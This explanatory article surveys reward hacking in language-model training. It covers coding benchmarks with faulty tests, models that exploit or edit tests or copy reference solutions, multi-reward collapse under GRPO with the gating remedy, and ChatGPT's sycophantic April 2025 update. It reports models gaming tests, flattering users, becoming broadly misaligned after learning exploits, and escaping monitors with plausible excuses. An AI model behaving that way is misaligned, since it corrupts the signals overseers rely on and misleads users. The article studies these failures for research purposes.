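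Wrong programs can also pass tests without any attempt to cheat, because the tests leave part of the task unchecked. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined public data used to train an open coding model, in which each example had been included because it passed its tests. Of 873 programs compared with the gold patch (the reference solution), 19.4% gave a different result on a case that the task description mentions. Many differences were harmless, such as results in a different order, but an AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 programs to be wrong, including one that removed security checks from a login system. Further AI reviews gave figures between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no person checked the labels.

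It is uncertain how much such errors harm coding ability. Rajan cites an experiment on short Python problems in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on new problems. Deliberate exploitation of tests may do more damage outside coding. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about exploits and trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to exploit the tests and also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage.

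*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in its training runs. Misaligned behaviour increased when the model began to exploit, but not in runs where it never learned to. When the training prompts presented exploits as acceptable, misaligned behaviour stayed close to the level in runs without exploitation. The harm therefore seems to depend partly on how the model learns to interpret exploits.

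### Tests that reject correct programs

Over the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

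In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct program that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify. Another 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, after a similar audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The two headline figures have different denominators, as the table shows. The number of faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the fifth-row percentages for SWE-bench Pro are calculated from OpenAI's figures.

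| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks that OpenAI examined closely | 138 | 286 |
| How it chose them | o3 did not solve them consistently | An automated filter marked them as likely to be faulty |
| Faulty tasks | About 82 | 200 (AI agents and a researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the examined tasks | 59.4% | 70% or 87% |
| Share of the whole benchmark | At least 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

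Neither sample was random, and OpenAI did not examine the remaining tasks as closely, so the true shares may be higher. The figures for SWE-bench Pro also include tasks whose tests are too weak, the fault engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, so not all of the 30% are tasks whose tests reject good work.

The tests had been faulty from the start, but as models improved, faulty tests came to account for a large part of their remaining failures. If the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%, barely above the best model.

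OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce some original fixes or task details from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the project's release notes. Tests that are too strict therefore favour a model that has memorised the fix over one that works out its own.

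Faulty tests can also reward cheating during training. Suppose that a task's tests reject every honest solution, but one attempt in eight passes by using a shortcut. The average reward is 0.125. If training weights each attempt by its reward minus that average, the shortcut gets a weight of 0.875 and becomes more likely, while every honest attempt becomes less likely. Such a task is an accidental version of those in ImpossibleBench. The Qwen Team found that faulty tasks were much more common among those that no attempt had solved. When it used an AI judge to filter out faulty tasks before training, results improved on two benchmarks and stayed about the same on a third.

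### Hidden tests, better tests and a second grader

Hiding the tests brought exploitation on ImpossibleBench close to zero, but it also made models worse at the ordinary tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests restored their performance on those tasks and stopped them from passing by editing the tests, but they could still write code to suit a particular test.

A model that cannot see the tests may still find the answer. SWE-bench Pro hid its tests, but *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied the reference solution from the internet on 351 tasks that it passed. With that source blocked, the model still passed 237 of them. It could therefore do about two thirds of these tasks without copying, which suggests that METR's standard method may sometimes understate a model's ability. Blocking one source may also leave the same information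 available elsewhere, so after each repair Luo and colleagues not only repeat the old exploit but also run new attempts and check how the model passes.

Dan and colleagues also repaired the tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing tasks that audits had flagged. When the engineers rewrote a description, a colleague who had not seen the original task or the gold patch had to solve the new version. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. This count is much higher than OpenAI's, partly because it includes 223 tasks that needed changes only to their grading files. Claude Opus 5 now passes 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. It was also one of two models whose failures helped identify faulty tasks, so faults that affected only other models were less likely to be found.

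Most of the repairs addressed tests that rejected good work. For 119 tasks, the main repair was to add a missing requirement to the description. Of the tasks whose tests were too weak, the team discarded 33 and strengthened the tests for one. Unsurprisingly, Rajan could still get a model to write wrong programs that passed the tests on 23 of 100 repaired tasks. That result shows that the tests can accept wrong programs, but not how often models usually submit them. On another 2026 benchmark, DeepSWE, the same kind of attack succeeded on 8% of tasks, but Rajan's AI reviewers confirmed only 0.9% of the passing programs from leading models as wrong.

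A test suite that is robust enough for one generation of models may not be robust enough for the next, because stronger models can find more wrong programs that pass. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, one model found such programs for 22.4% of tasks, and a newer model found them for 57.8% with the same tests and prompt. The prompt included part of the gold patch, and without it the newer model's rate was 32%.

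Adding tests can also cause more correct programs to be rejected. Rajan had a model write new tests to block known wrong programs, and 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the gold patch. Developers can first run each new test on the gold patch, but a test that the gold patch passes may still reject a different correct solution. *SWE-ABS* tries to prevent this by avoiding tests that depend on details of the gold patch.

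A grader used alongside the tests can examine what they don't cover, including how the model reached its answer. When the Qwen Team changed the training reward to penalise attempts that triggered its monitor, passes with a suspected shortcut fell from 28.57% of attempts to 0.56%, and passes without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a team that looked only at the tests would have concluded that the monitor had made the model worse.

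But the same monitor both trained the model and counted its shortcuts, so the decline could partly reflect shortcuts the monitor missed. The Qwen Team tried to limit this by having another AI reviewer look for new shortcuts during training. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, AI monitors caught 86–89% of exploits on short problems but only 42–65% on the more realistic ones. Some exploits escaped because the model gave a plausible excuse, such as supporting older versions of the software. METR warns that if future models misbehave much less often, they may have learned to avoid detection.

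The objective is still a single anchor after adding hidden tests, better tests or a sealed environment. The reward depends only on whether the program passes, and these repairs make a pass better evidence that the program behaves as it should. A test suite combines its tests by the minimum rule, so the program must pass all of them, but they all check the program's behavior. The objective becomes composite when the reward also depends on something that can conflict with the tests, such as whether the model took a shortcut, or how short or fast the program is. METR's standard method is a gate, because a pass counts only if METR detects no cheating. Its estimate of 11.3 hours therefore comes from a composite score, while its estimate of over 270 hours comes from the original pass-or-fail result.

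A penalty like the Qwen Team's brings back the problem of choosing weights. Suppose that a pass earns 1, an attempt that triggers the monitor loses λ, and the monitor catches 65% of exploits, the best rate on the realistic ImpossibleBench tasks. An exploit that passes then earns, on average,

1 − 0.65λ.

If λ is 1, a pass that triggers the monitor earns nothing, just as it would under a gate. Exploits still earn 0.35 on average, which is more than honest work earns on tasks the model would solve honestly less than 35% of the time. Exploits earn less on average than honest failures only if λ exceeds 1.54, but then an honest pass that triggers the monitor by mistake also earns less than an honest failure.

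Developers can avoid this choice by keeping the second grader out of the reward and using it only to audit samples. Passing the tests then remains the only objective, and the model has no direct incentive to deceive the second grader. But exploits still earn the full reward until someone fixes the tests.

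## Correct answers plus a second reward: how adding a metric can destroy the first

The Qwen Team penalised shortcuts so that a pass would be better evidence that a program worked. Developers also add rewards for qualities they want for their own sake, such as short answers or fast programs. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show that such a reward can destroy most of a model's ability to give correct answers, even though correctness is still scored and the check on it works. They use the term *multi-reward hacking* for cases where the policy with the highest combined reward does worse on the true objective than another policy with a lower combined reward.

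### Why the easier reward wins

Their experiments use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common method for training language models on rewards. As in the training of coding models, GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. It also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to get the answer's *advantage*. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

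To explain the failure, Li and colleagues analyse a simple model with two rewards, each either 0 or 1. The primary reward might be for correctness and the auxiliary reward for brevity. The policy chooses among three actions: aim for correctness, aim for brevity, or do something that earns neither reward. Two numbers describe the task:

- *Compatibility* is the chance that an answer earns both rewards at once. It is the same whether the policy aims for correctness or for brevity.
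- The *primary success rate* is the chance that an answer aimed at correctness is correct, given that it doesn't earn both rewards.

An answer aimed at brevity is always short, because any model can write a short answer. The table shows the results for a compatibility of 0.1 and a primary success rate of 0.9. The true reward is 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity, on the assumption that designers care mostly about correctness.

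| Action | Both | Brevity only | Correctness only | Neither | Average of the two rewards | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim for brevity | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Aim for correctness | 10% | 0% | 81% | 9% | 0.505 | 0.83 |

Aiming for correctness is more than four times as valuable as aiming for brevity, but it fails 9% of the time, while aiming for brevity never fails. Aiming for brevity therefore scores slightly higher if the score is the plain average of the two rewards.

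The theorem covers every combining rule that treats the two rewards alike, never lowers the score when a reward rises, and gives more for one success than for none. If compatibility and the primary success rate are both below 1, GRPO's average updates drive the probability of aiming for brevity towards 1, whatever the starting policy. The two actions are equally likely to earn both rewards together. The rest of the time, aiming for brevity always earns credit for one success, while aiming for correctness earns it only sometimes because the primary success rate is below 1.

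The score includes everything the designers care about, unlike the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The problem is in the weights, which give a short wrong answer as much reward as a long correct one. Designers who valued correctness and brevity equally would have no complaint about the result. In this example, it counts as hacking only if the designers value correctness at least about 1.1 times as much as brevity.

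The decline can also start late. In one calculation, the policy initially aims for correctness 45% of the time and for brevity 5% of the time. Training first makes both more common and the useless action less common, so the true reward rises, and a check at this stage would show only improvement. Brevity then displaces correctness, reaching 99% after about 10,000 updates.

The theorem depends on a shortcut that always works. Its mathematical model also has no action that aims for an answer both short and correct, so the policy cannot learn to earn both rewards more often. Real language models can learn to do this, so the experiments matter more than the theorem.

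### What happened to language models

Li and colleagues trained models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 1.7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. The primary reward was always correctness, which they checked against a known answer or a set of tests. They invented four auxiliary rewards:

- *Brief:* the answer is under 200 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes).
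- *Negative:* the final answer is a negative number, which is right for only about 5% of the problems.
- *Fast:* the program runs in under 60 milliseconds.
- *No-op:* the program stops within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did.

Some correct answers can also earn the reward for brevity or the reward for speed. The other two rewards imitate a flaw in a grader. The table shows pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct, for two Qwen models on math problems held back from training.

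| Training reward | 4B, brief | Average length (tokens) | 4B, negative | 1.7B, brief | 1.7B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 0.138 | 0.026 |
| Sum, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 0.202 | 0.040 |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 0.142 | 0.387 |
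| Constraint | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 | 0.140 | 0.035 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 | 0.151 | 0.033 |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 0.453 | 0.494 |

The length column refers to the 4B model with the brevity reward. With the plain sum, this model stopped working through problems and wrote a nine-token template containing a guess. Its guesses were right about a fifth of the time, so it still outscored the untrained model. But training cut answers off at 512 tokens, and the untrained model's answers averaged 497, so many were probably unfinished. Part of the gain from training on correctness alone may come from learning to finish in time.

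The combined score did not show the failure. For single attempts by the 4B model, the average of correctness and brevity was 0.60 after training on the sum, compared with 0.57 after training with the gate and 0.35 after training on correctness alone. A developer who compared only these averages would have picked the model that guesses. Li and colleagues saw the failure because they plotted correctness separately.

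Programming gave similar results. The 4B model's pass@4 was 0.593 with correctness alone. Adding the speed reward lowered it to 0.350, as the model learned to write fast programs that were wrong. Adding the no-op reward lowered it to 0.108. The untrained model had scored 0.459, so training on either sum of rewards made the model worse.

Summing the rewards isn't always this destructive. With a brevity limit of 128 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to reason within the limit, and its accuracy stayed between 0.55 and 0.62, compared with 0.766 for correctness alone and 0.627 for the gate. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model ended at 0.579 with an added brevity reward, compared with 0.708 for correctness alone. With the negative-number reward, the same model matched training on correctness alone for most of the run and then collapsed to 0.044, so it would have looked safe in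 a shorter experiment.

### Why a smaller weight may only delay the collapse

Li and colleagues found that giving the auxiliary reward less weight delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. They tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 in the 1.7B model's negative-number runs, and every run ended with almost all answers negative and an accuracy of 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.31 when correctness was the only reward.

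The cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose that the model writes eight answers to a hard problem, all of them wrong, and two of them are short. If brevity has a weight of 0.1, the short answers earn 0.1 and the others nothing. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.0433, so each short answer has an advantage of

(0.1 − 0.025) / 0.0433 = 1.73.

With a weight of 0.5 or 0.001, the short answers' advantage is still 1.73, because the weight multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction and cancels out. If one of the six long answers is correct and earns 0.9, its advantage is 2.62 and the short answers' advantage falls to −0.13. A small weight therefore protects correctness on problems the model sometimes solves, but not on those it never solves.

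Such problems are common early in training. The untrained 1.7B model was right in 6.8% of its attempts, and at that average rate at least 57% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer. The 4B model kept its accuracy with a weight of 0.1 on negative numbers, perhaps because it learned to solve the problems sooner. It did not keep its accuracy with the same weight on brevity. A weight that is safe for one model or reward may be unsafe for another.

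A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so a small weight has a correspondingly small effect. Li and colleagues tested it only with equal weights, and the Qwen models collapsed in the same way. It is not yet known whether the variant would be safe with a small weight.

### The minimum, constraints and separate normalisation

The theorem does not apply to the minimum, because the minimum gives no reward for a short wrong answer. But it also gives no reward for a long correct one. In the brevity experiment, a 300-token worked solution earned nothing, while a nine-token guess earned the full reward whenever it was right, so the model learned to guess.

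In the negative-number experiment, the minimum of the two rewards could be above zero only on the 5% of problems with a negative solution. The 1.7B model learned slowly and reached 0.387. The 4B model came to give negative answers 76% of the time. It had been rewarded only for negative answers, and every answer to the other problems earned zero, so training didn't discourage it from answering those with negative numbers too.

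The constrained version aims to maximise correctness while keeping the share of answers that earn the auxiliary reward at half or more. It raises the weight on the auxiliary reward when the share is below half and lowers it when the share is above. After the auxiliary reward took over, its weight fell to zero within about twenty steps and training continued on correctness alone, but the Qwen models did not recover. By then they almost never wrote out a solution, so there was probably little good work left for training to reinforce.

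This is a harsh test of constraints, because half of all answers cannot be both negative and correct when only 5% of the problems have a negative solution. Li and colleagues also added the rewards together before normalising them (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation). In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis and de Schaetzen (2026) show that with this order, changing the weight on one constraint also alters the balance between the main reward and any other constraints. They normalise each component separately, and report that their models kept to the constraints better in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, without losing performance. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a constrained method that also computes a separate advantage for each reward. The failure in Li and colleagues'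 experiments is therefore evidence against only one form of constrained training, tested with one demanding target.

Normalising each reward separately doesn't solve the problem when it gives them all equal influence, which is the wrong aim if one reward matters more. *MO-GRPO* (2025) rescales each reward by how much it varies, to prevent training from optimising one at the expense of the others. This method did better than GRPO in tests that included machine translation and instruction following, but in Li and colleagues' experiments it collapsed much as the sum of the rewards did.

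In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA report a more favourable result with a similar method. They point out that GRPO can discard useful differences. Two answers with total rewards of 0 and 1 get the same advantages as two answers with totals of 0 and 2. GDPO normalises each reward within the group, adds the results and then rescales the sums across the whole training batch. The researchers used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy was 55.4% before training, 50.2% after GRPO with the plain sum and 53.1% after GDPO. On an easier benchmark, neither method reduced accuracy.

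The length limit probably explains the difference. A model can solve many problems in 4,000 tokens but few in 200, so the two rewards conflict much less under the longer limit. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' theory. From the starting point described above, and with a primary success rate of 0.9, MO-GRPO ends with brevity when compatibility is 0.1 but with correctness when it is 0.2.

### Trust-anchored gating

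Li and colleagues' remedy, *trust-anchored gating*, gives credit for the auxiliary reward only if the answer earns the anchor reward. With P for the anchor and A for the auxiliary reward, the formula is

reward = P × (1 + λA) / (1 + λ),

where λ sets how much the auxiliary reward adds. The experiments use λ = 1. The table compares the gate with three other rules.

| The answer is | Sum, equal weights | Sum, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Minimum | Gate |
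|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither correct nor short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short but wrong | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct but long | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Correct and short | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gate differs from the minimum only in the third row, where it still rewards the model for solving problems that it cannot solve briefly. A second theorem shows that in the two-reward model, the gate leads to the action aimed at correctness from any starting point. The result holds for every positive λ, provided the primary success rate is above zero and compatibility is below 1. In the example with compatibility 0.1, aiming for brevity earns an average of 0.10 under the gate, while aiming for correctness earns 0.505.

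With the gate, the 4B model's answers were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone, and its pass@4 was about five points lower. Performance didn't depend much on λ, with values from 0.25 to 4 giving the 1.7B model accuracies between 0.254 and 0.282. The gate also worked with correctness, brevity and negative numbers in one reward, where the 4B model reached an accuracy of 0.452, compared with 0.018 for the sum.

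But the gate doesn't stop a model from giving short wrong answers. About 7% of the 1.7B model's answers were short and wrong after training on correctness alone, compared with 39% after training with the gate. The gate gives these answers no credit, so the model probably learned to answer briefly on problems it can solve and then did the same on problems it can't.

### Choosing the anchor by how little the policy moves

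In these experiments, correctness was the obvious anchor. When the choice is less obvious, Li and colleagues propose training a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps. They then measure how far each copy has moved from the reference policy, using the KL divergence from the new policy to the old one, divided by the number of tokens generated. The reward that moved its copy least becomes the anchor, and joint training starts again from the original model.

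The idea is that the reference policy rarely takes the shortcuts that an exploitable reward encourages, so a model that adopts one has to move far from it. In the 1.7B negative-number experiment, the copy trained on negative numbers moved 4.25 units per token and the one trained on correctness moved 0.18. The narrowest margin was 1.46 to 0.52, and correctness won every election. The measurement has to use text from the new policy, because text from the reference policy almost never contains the shortcut. When Li and colleagues used the reference policy's text, brevity would have beaten correctness for the 4B model.

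If a reward moves the model only slightly, the model already tended to do what was rewarded, but the reward may still be wrong. In the two-reward model, a copy that fully adopts an action moves by −log p, where p is the action's original probability. If the policy first aims for brevity 5% of the time and for correctness 45%, the distances are 3.00 and 0.80, and correctness wins the election because its distance is smaller. If the policy starts at 60% and 10%, the distances are 0.51 and 2.30, and brevity wins. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the shortcut is the rarer behaviour.

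A useless reward could also be chosen as the anchor. If a faulty test rejects every program, all answers in a group earn zero, every advantage is zero and the copy doesn't change at all. A good test of a skill the model hasn't learned might not be chosen, because learning the skill takes a large change. None of the published elections involved a choice between two plausible anchors, or between a sound one and a broken one.

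A gate also has every flaw of its anchor. If a program passes exploitable tests by returning a stored answer, it will often be fast too. The gate would then give it the full reward of 1, while a slower program that computes the answer would get 0.5. Li and colleagues could not have detected this failure, because they used the same kind of correctness check for training and evaluation.

### Other tests of the gate

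Other researchers turned to gates after similar failures. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training with reinforcement learning, describes a search agent whose rewards for citing evidence and keeping costs down had come at the expense of correct answers. The fix was to multiply those rewards by a factor that rises smoothly from zero for a completely wrong answer to 0.73 for a perfect one. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports the reverse of the brevity problem. The researchers added a reward for length to keep a model's reasoning from becoming too short. The model then wrote repetitive nonsense up to the maximum length, and its accuracy collapsed. They proposed rewarding length only when the final answer is correct.

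Liu and colleagues tested a gate that rewarded answers for staying under 4,000 tokens only if the answers were correct. Accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO and from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO. More answers exceeded the limit, 12.3% instead of 0.2% with GDPO, so the gate had given correctness priority over length. Without the gate, halving the weight on the length reward hardly changed the share of answers over the limit.

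Giving the auxiliary reward only for correct answers can still fail if that reward has no natural stopping point. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward that gave correct answers a bonus for every token saved. Before this training, the model scored 88.8% on a standard set of 500 problems. Two training runs differed only in their random starting conditions. In one, accuracy fell to 84.4% while outputs became 59% shorter. In the other, accuracy fell to 59.6%.

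GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation may again be the cause. If all the answers in a group are correct, their rewards differ only because of length. Suppose half have 1,000 tokens and half have 1,010. With the bonus that Lee and colleagues used, the rewards differ by less than 0.0004, but after the division the advantages are +1 and −1. Training therefore keeps favoring shorter answers until the model no longer has room to reason. Li and colleagues' limit of 200 tokens avoids this because answers already under the limit earn nothing extra for being shorter.

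Lee and colleagues conclude that fixed limits are stable whether or not they apply to wrong answers. Li and colleagues' results contradict this as a general rule, because a fixed limit in a plain sum caused several of the collapses they reported.

Both of Li and colleagues' theorems assume that correctness is all or nothing. A partial score, such as the share of tests passed, creates a further problem. Suppose one program passes 80% of its tests but is slow, and another passes 70% and is fast. With λ = 1, the gate's formula gives the slow program 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the fast one 0.7, even though the slow one passes more tests. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes reversals of this kind in training with gated rewards. Its method adjusts the auxiliary scores so that an answer with a higher primary reward never gets a lower auxiliary score. Answers with the highest possible primary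 reward get equal auxiliary scores, though one variant lifts this restriction for auxiliary rewards that usually agree with the primary one. Across mathematics, code, instruction following and writing, both variants scored higher on average than the alternatives, including training without the gated rewards.

*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) objects that an all-or-nothing gate discards useful differences among the answers it excludes. For example, a wrong answer with one slip and one that is pure guesswork both earn zero. The paper's method keeps the auxiliary information but combines the advantages so that the primary reward keeps priority.

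Combining two rewards can also prevent shortcuts without an anchor, if the shortcut that raises one lowers the other. *Two is better than one* (2026) trains models on rewards computed from their own outputs, with no answer key. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on one reward alone shrank the answers to about 100 tokens, while training on the other made them longer and more erratic. Combining the rewards blocked both shortcuts at first, but training still collapsed by step 260 unless the researchers also restrained how the policy could change.

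### What training changed, and what nobody changed

The collapses in Li and colleagues' experiments are clear cases of policy-induced shift, because the problems, graders and rewards stayed the same while the models' answers changed. Before training, 1.1% of the 4B model's answers were under 200 tokens and 0.5% were negative numbers. Training on the sum of correctness and the corresponding second reward raised each share to nearly all answers. But a shortcut can also be common before training. Of the programs the untrained 1.7B model wrote, 64% already stopped within 3 milliseconds, and the no-op reward raised this to 98%.

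Li and colleagues used synthetic auxiliary rewards, unlike the user-feedback signal that OpenAI added to ChatGPT's training in 2025, and tested on held-out problems that resembled the training problems. Their results therefore show how a gate behaves as training with it changes the policy, but not how well the trained model performs with new subjects, different users or a changed grader.

Lee and colleagues offer some evidence on harder problems. The table gives their model's accuracy on the standard problems and three harder sets. They evaluated the version trained on correctness alone after 1,000 steps and the other two versions after 1,200.

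| Training | MATH-500 | MATH-Hard | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 76.4% | 30.0% | 55.3% |
| Correctness alone | 88.8% | 77.6% | 33.3% | 56.2% |
| Gated brevity bonus, the run that did not collapse | 84.4% | 70.9% | 10.0% | 33.2% |
| Gated bonus that adapts during training | 88.4% | 78.1% | 36.7% | 55.3% |

The fixed bonus lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on the standard problems and by 22.1 on OlympiadBench. OlympiadBench has 674 problems, so its figures are more reliable than those for AIME 2025, which has only 30. A team that tested only on the standard set would have thought the loss modest. The adaptive version, which reduces the bonus when accuracy falls by two points or more, avoided nearly all of the loss and still shortened answers to the standard problems by 62%. It works only while someone keeps measuring accuracy, and Lee and colleagues tested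 it on a single small model.

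## ChatGPT in April 2025: a user-feedback signal added to the primary reward

In April 2025, OpenAI added an auxiliary reward based on users' approval when it trained an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the new model was *sycophantic*: it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

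### The update and the rollback

OpenAI began to release the update on 24 April and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it prominently. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that users complained on social media. OpenAI was also monitoring early use, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

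OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published guidelines, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is a reasonable proxy for usefulness because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

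The update also changed the model's use of memory and added fresher data. OpenAI tests many such adjustments separately and then combines them in one model. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how testing each change separately could miss this. Suppose the old training favours an honest answer over a flattering one by a margin of 0.25, and each of three changes reduces that margin by 0.10. The honest answer still leads by 0.15 after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.05 after all three.

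The diagnosis is plausible, since Li and colleagues showed under controlled conditions that an added reward can displace the primary one. But OpenAI's two posts do not give the weights on the signals or compare models trained with and without each change (an *ablation*), so outsiders cannot tell whether the thumbs data was the main cause. In the earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and does not mention the other changes.

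### A similar experiment with published weights

Meta had tried something similar and published the reward weights. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and used it alongside reward models for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). They then tested three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

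| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even in reply to gibberish. Since hearts are rare, that version's 28% gain amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages.

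Before Meta used the heart predictor in training, its average score across ten earlier models had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts that users gave. But none of those models had been trained to earn hearts, so Meta could not infer from the correlation what such training would do. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, a form of gate. They examined tone and farewells rather than agreement with users' mistakes, so their results support the general mechanism but do not confirm OpenAI's account of its own model.

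### Why the tests before launch gave false comfort

Before launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the new model's quality. Its offline evaluations, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers who talked with it said that it "felt" slightly off, though OpenAI says they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems.

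OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well, and later called the decision wrong. A New York Times investigation suggests that the internal warning was clearer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports the investigation's findings that this version won the A/B test because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone considered it too sycophantic.

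Passing several tests is evidence against a fault only if updates with that fault are less likely to pass. Suppose one candidate update in ten is too sycophantic, and an offline test passes 80% of sycophantic updates and 80% of the others. An update that passes still has a 10% chance of being too sycophantic, even if it passes five tests like this.

A test based on users' approval can mislead, because a pass can be evidence that an update is sycophantic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an update has a 10% chance of being sycophantic, and that the test passes 90% of sycophantic updates and 60% of the others. A pass raises the chance to 14%. Suppose also that testers would say that 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of the others feel off. If their errors are independent of the users', hearing from them that an update that passed feels off raises the chance to 33%. A vague warning from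 a few people can therefore deserve more weight than a set of good scores.

The A/B test also overlapped with the training reward, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data it had just used for training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would therefore probably do well on the test.

### Personal advice and the meaning of a thumbs-up

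OpenAI says, without giving figures, that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of even a year earlier. If so, the inputs had changed, and so had how closely users' approval of an answer matched its benefit to them. A programmer who receives faulty code will often find out when it fails to run, but a person who is told that a quarrel was entirely the other side's fault may like the answer and never learn that it was bad advice.

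Training also changed the model's behavior. The thumbs data must have come from conversations with earlier versions of ChatGPT, and the new model was noticeably more sycophantic than the version it replaced.

Evidence from another chatbot shows how user approval can fail as a signal in personal conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) used AI classifiers to look for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs, so these cases would barely affect an average over all users.

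They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The share of thumbs-up ratings was above the baseline for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and for those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below the baseline when users had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that went against their own values, often with regret. This pattern suggests that thumbs data can capture harm only when users notice it. The study could not show how the same users would have rated a better answer.

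### Measuring sycophancy directly

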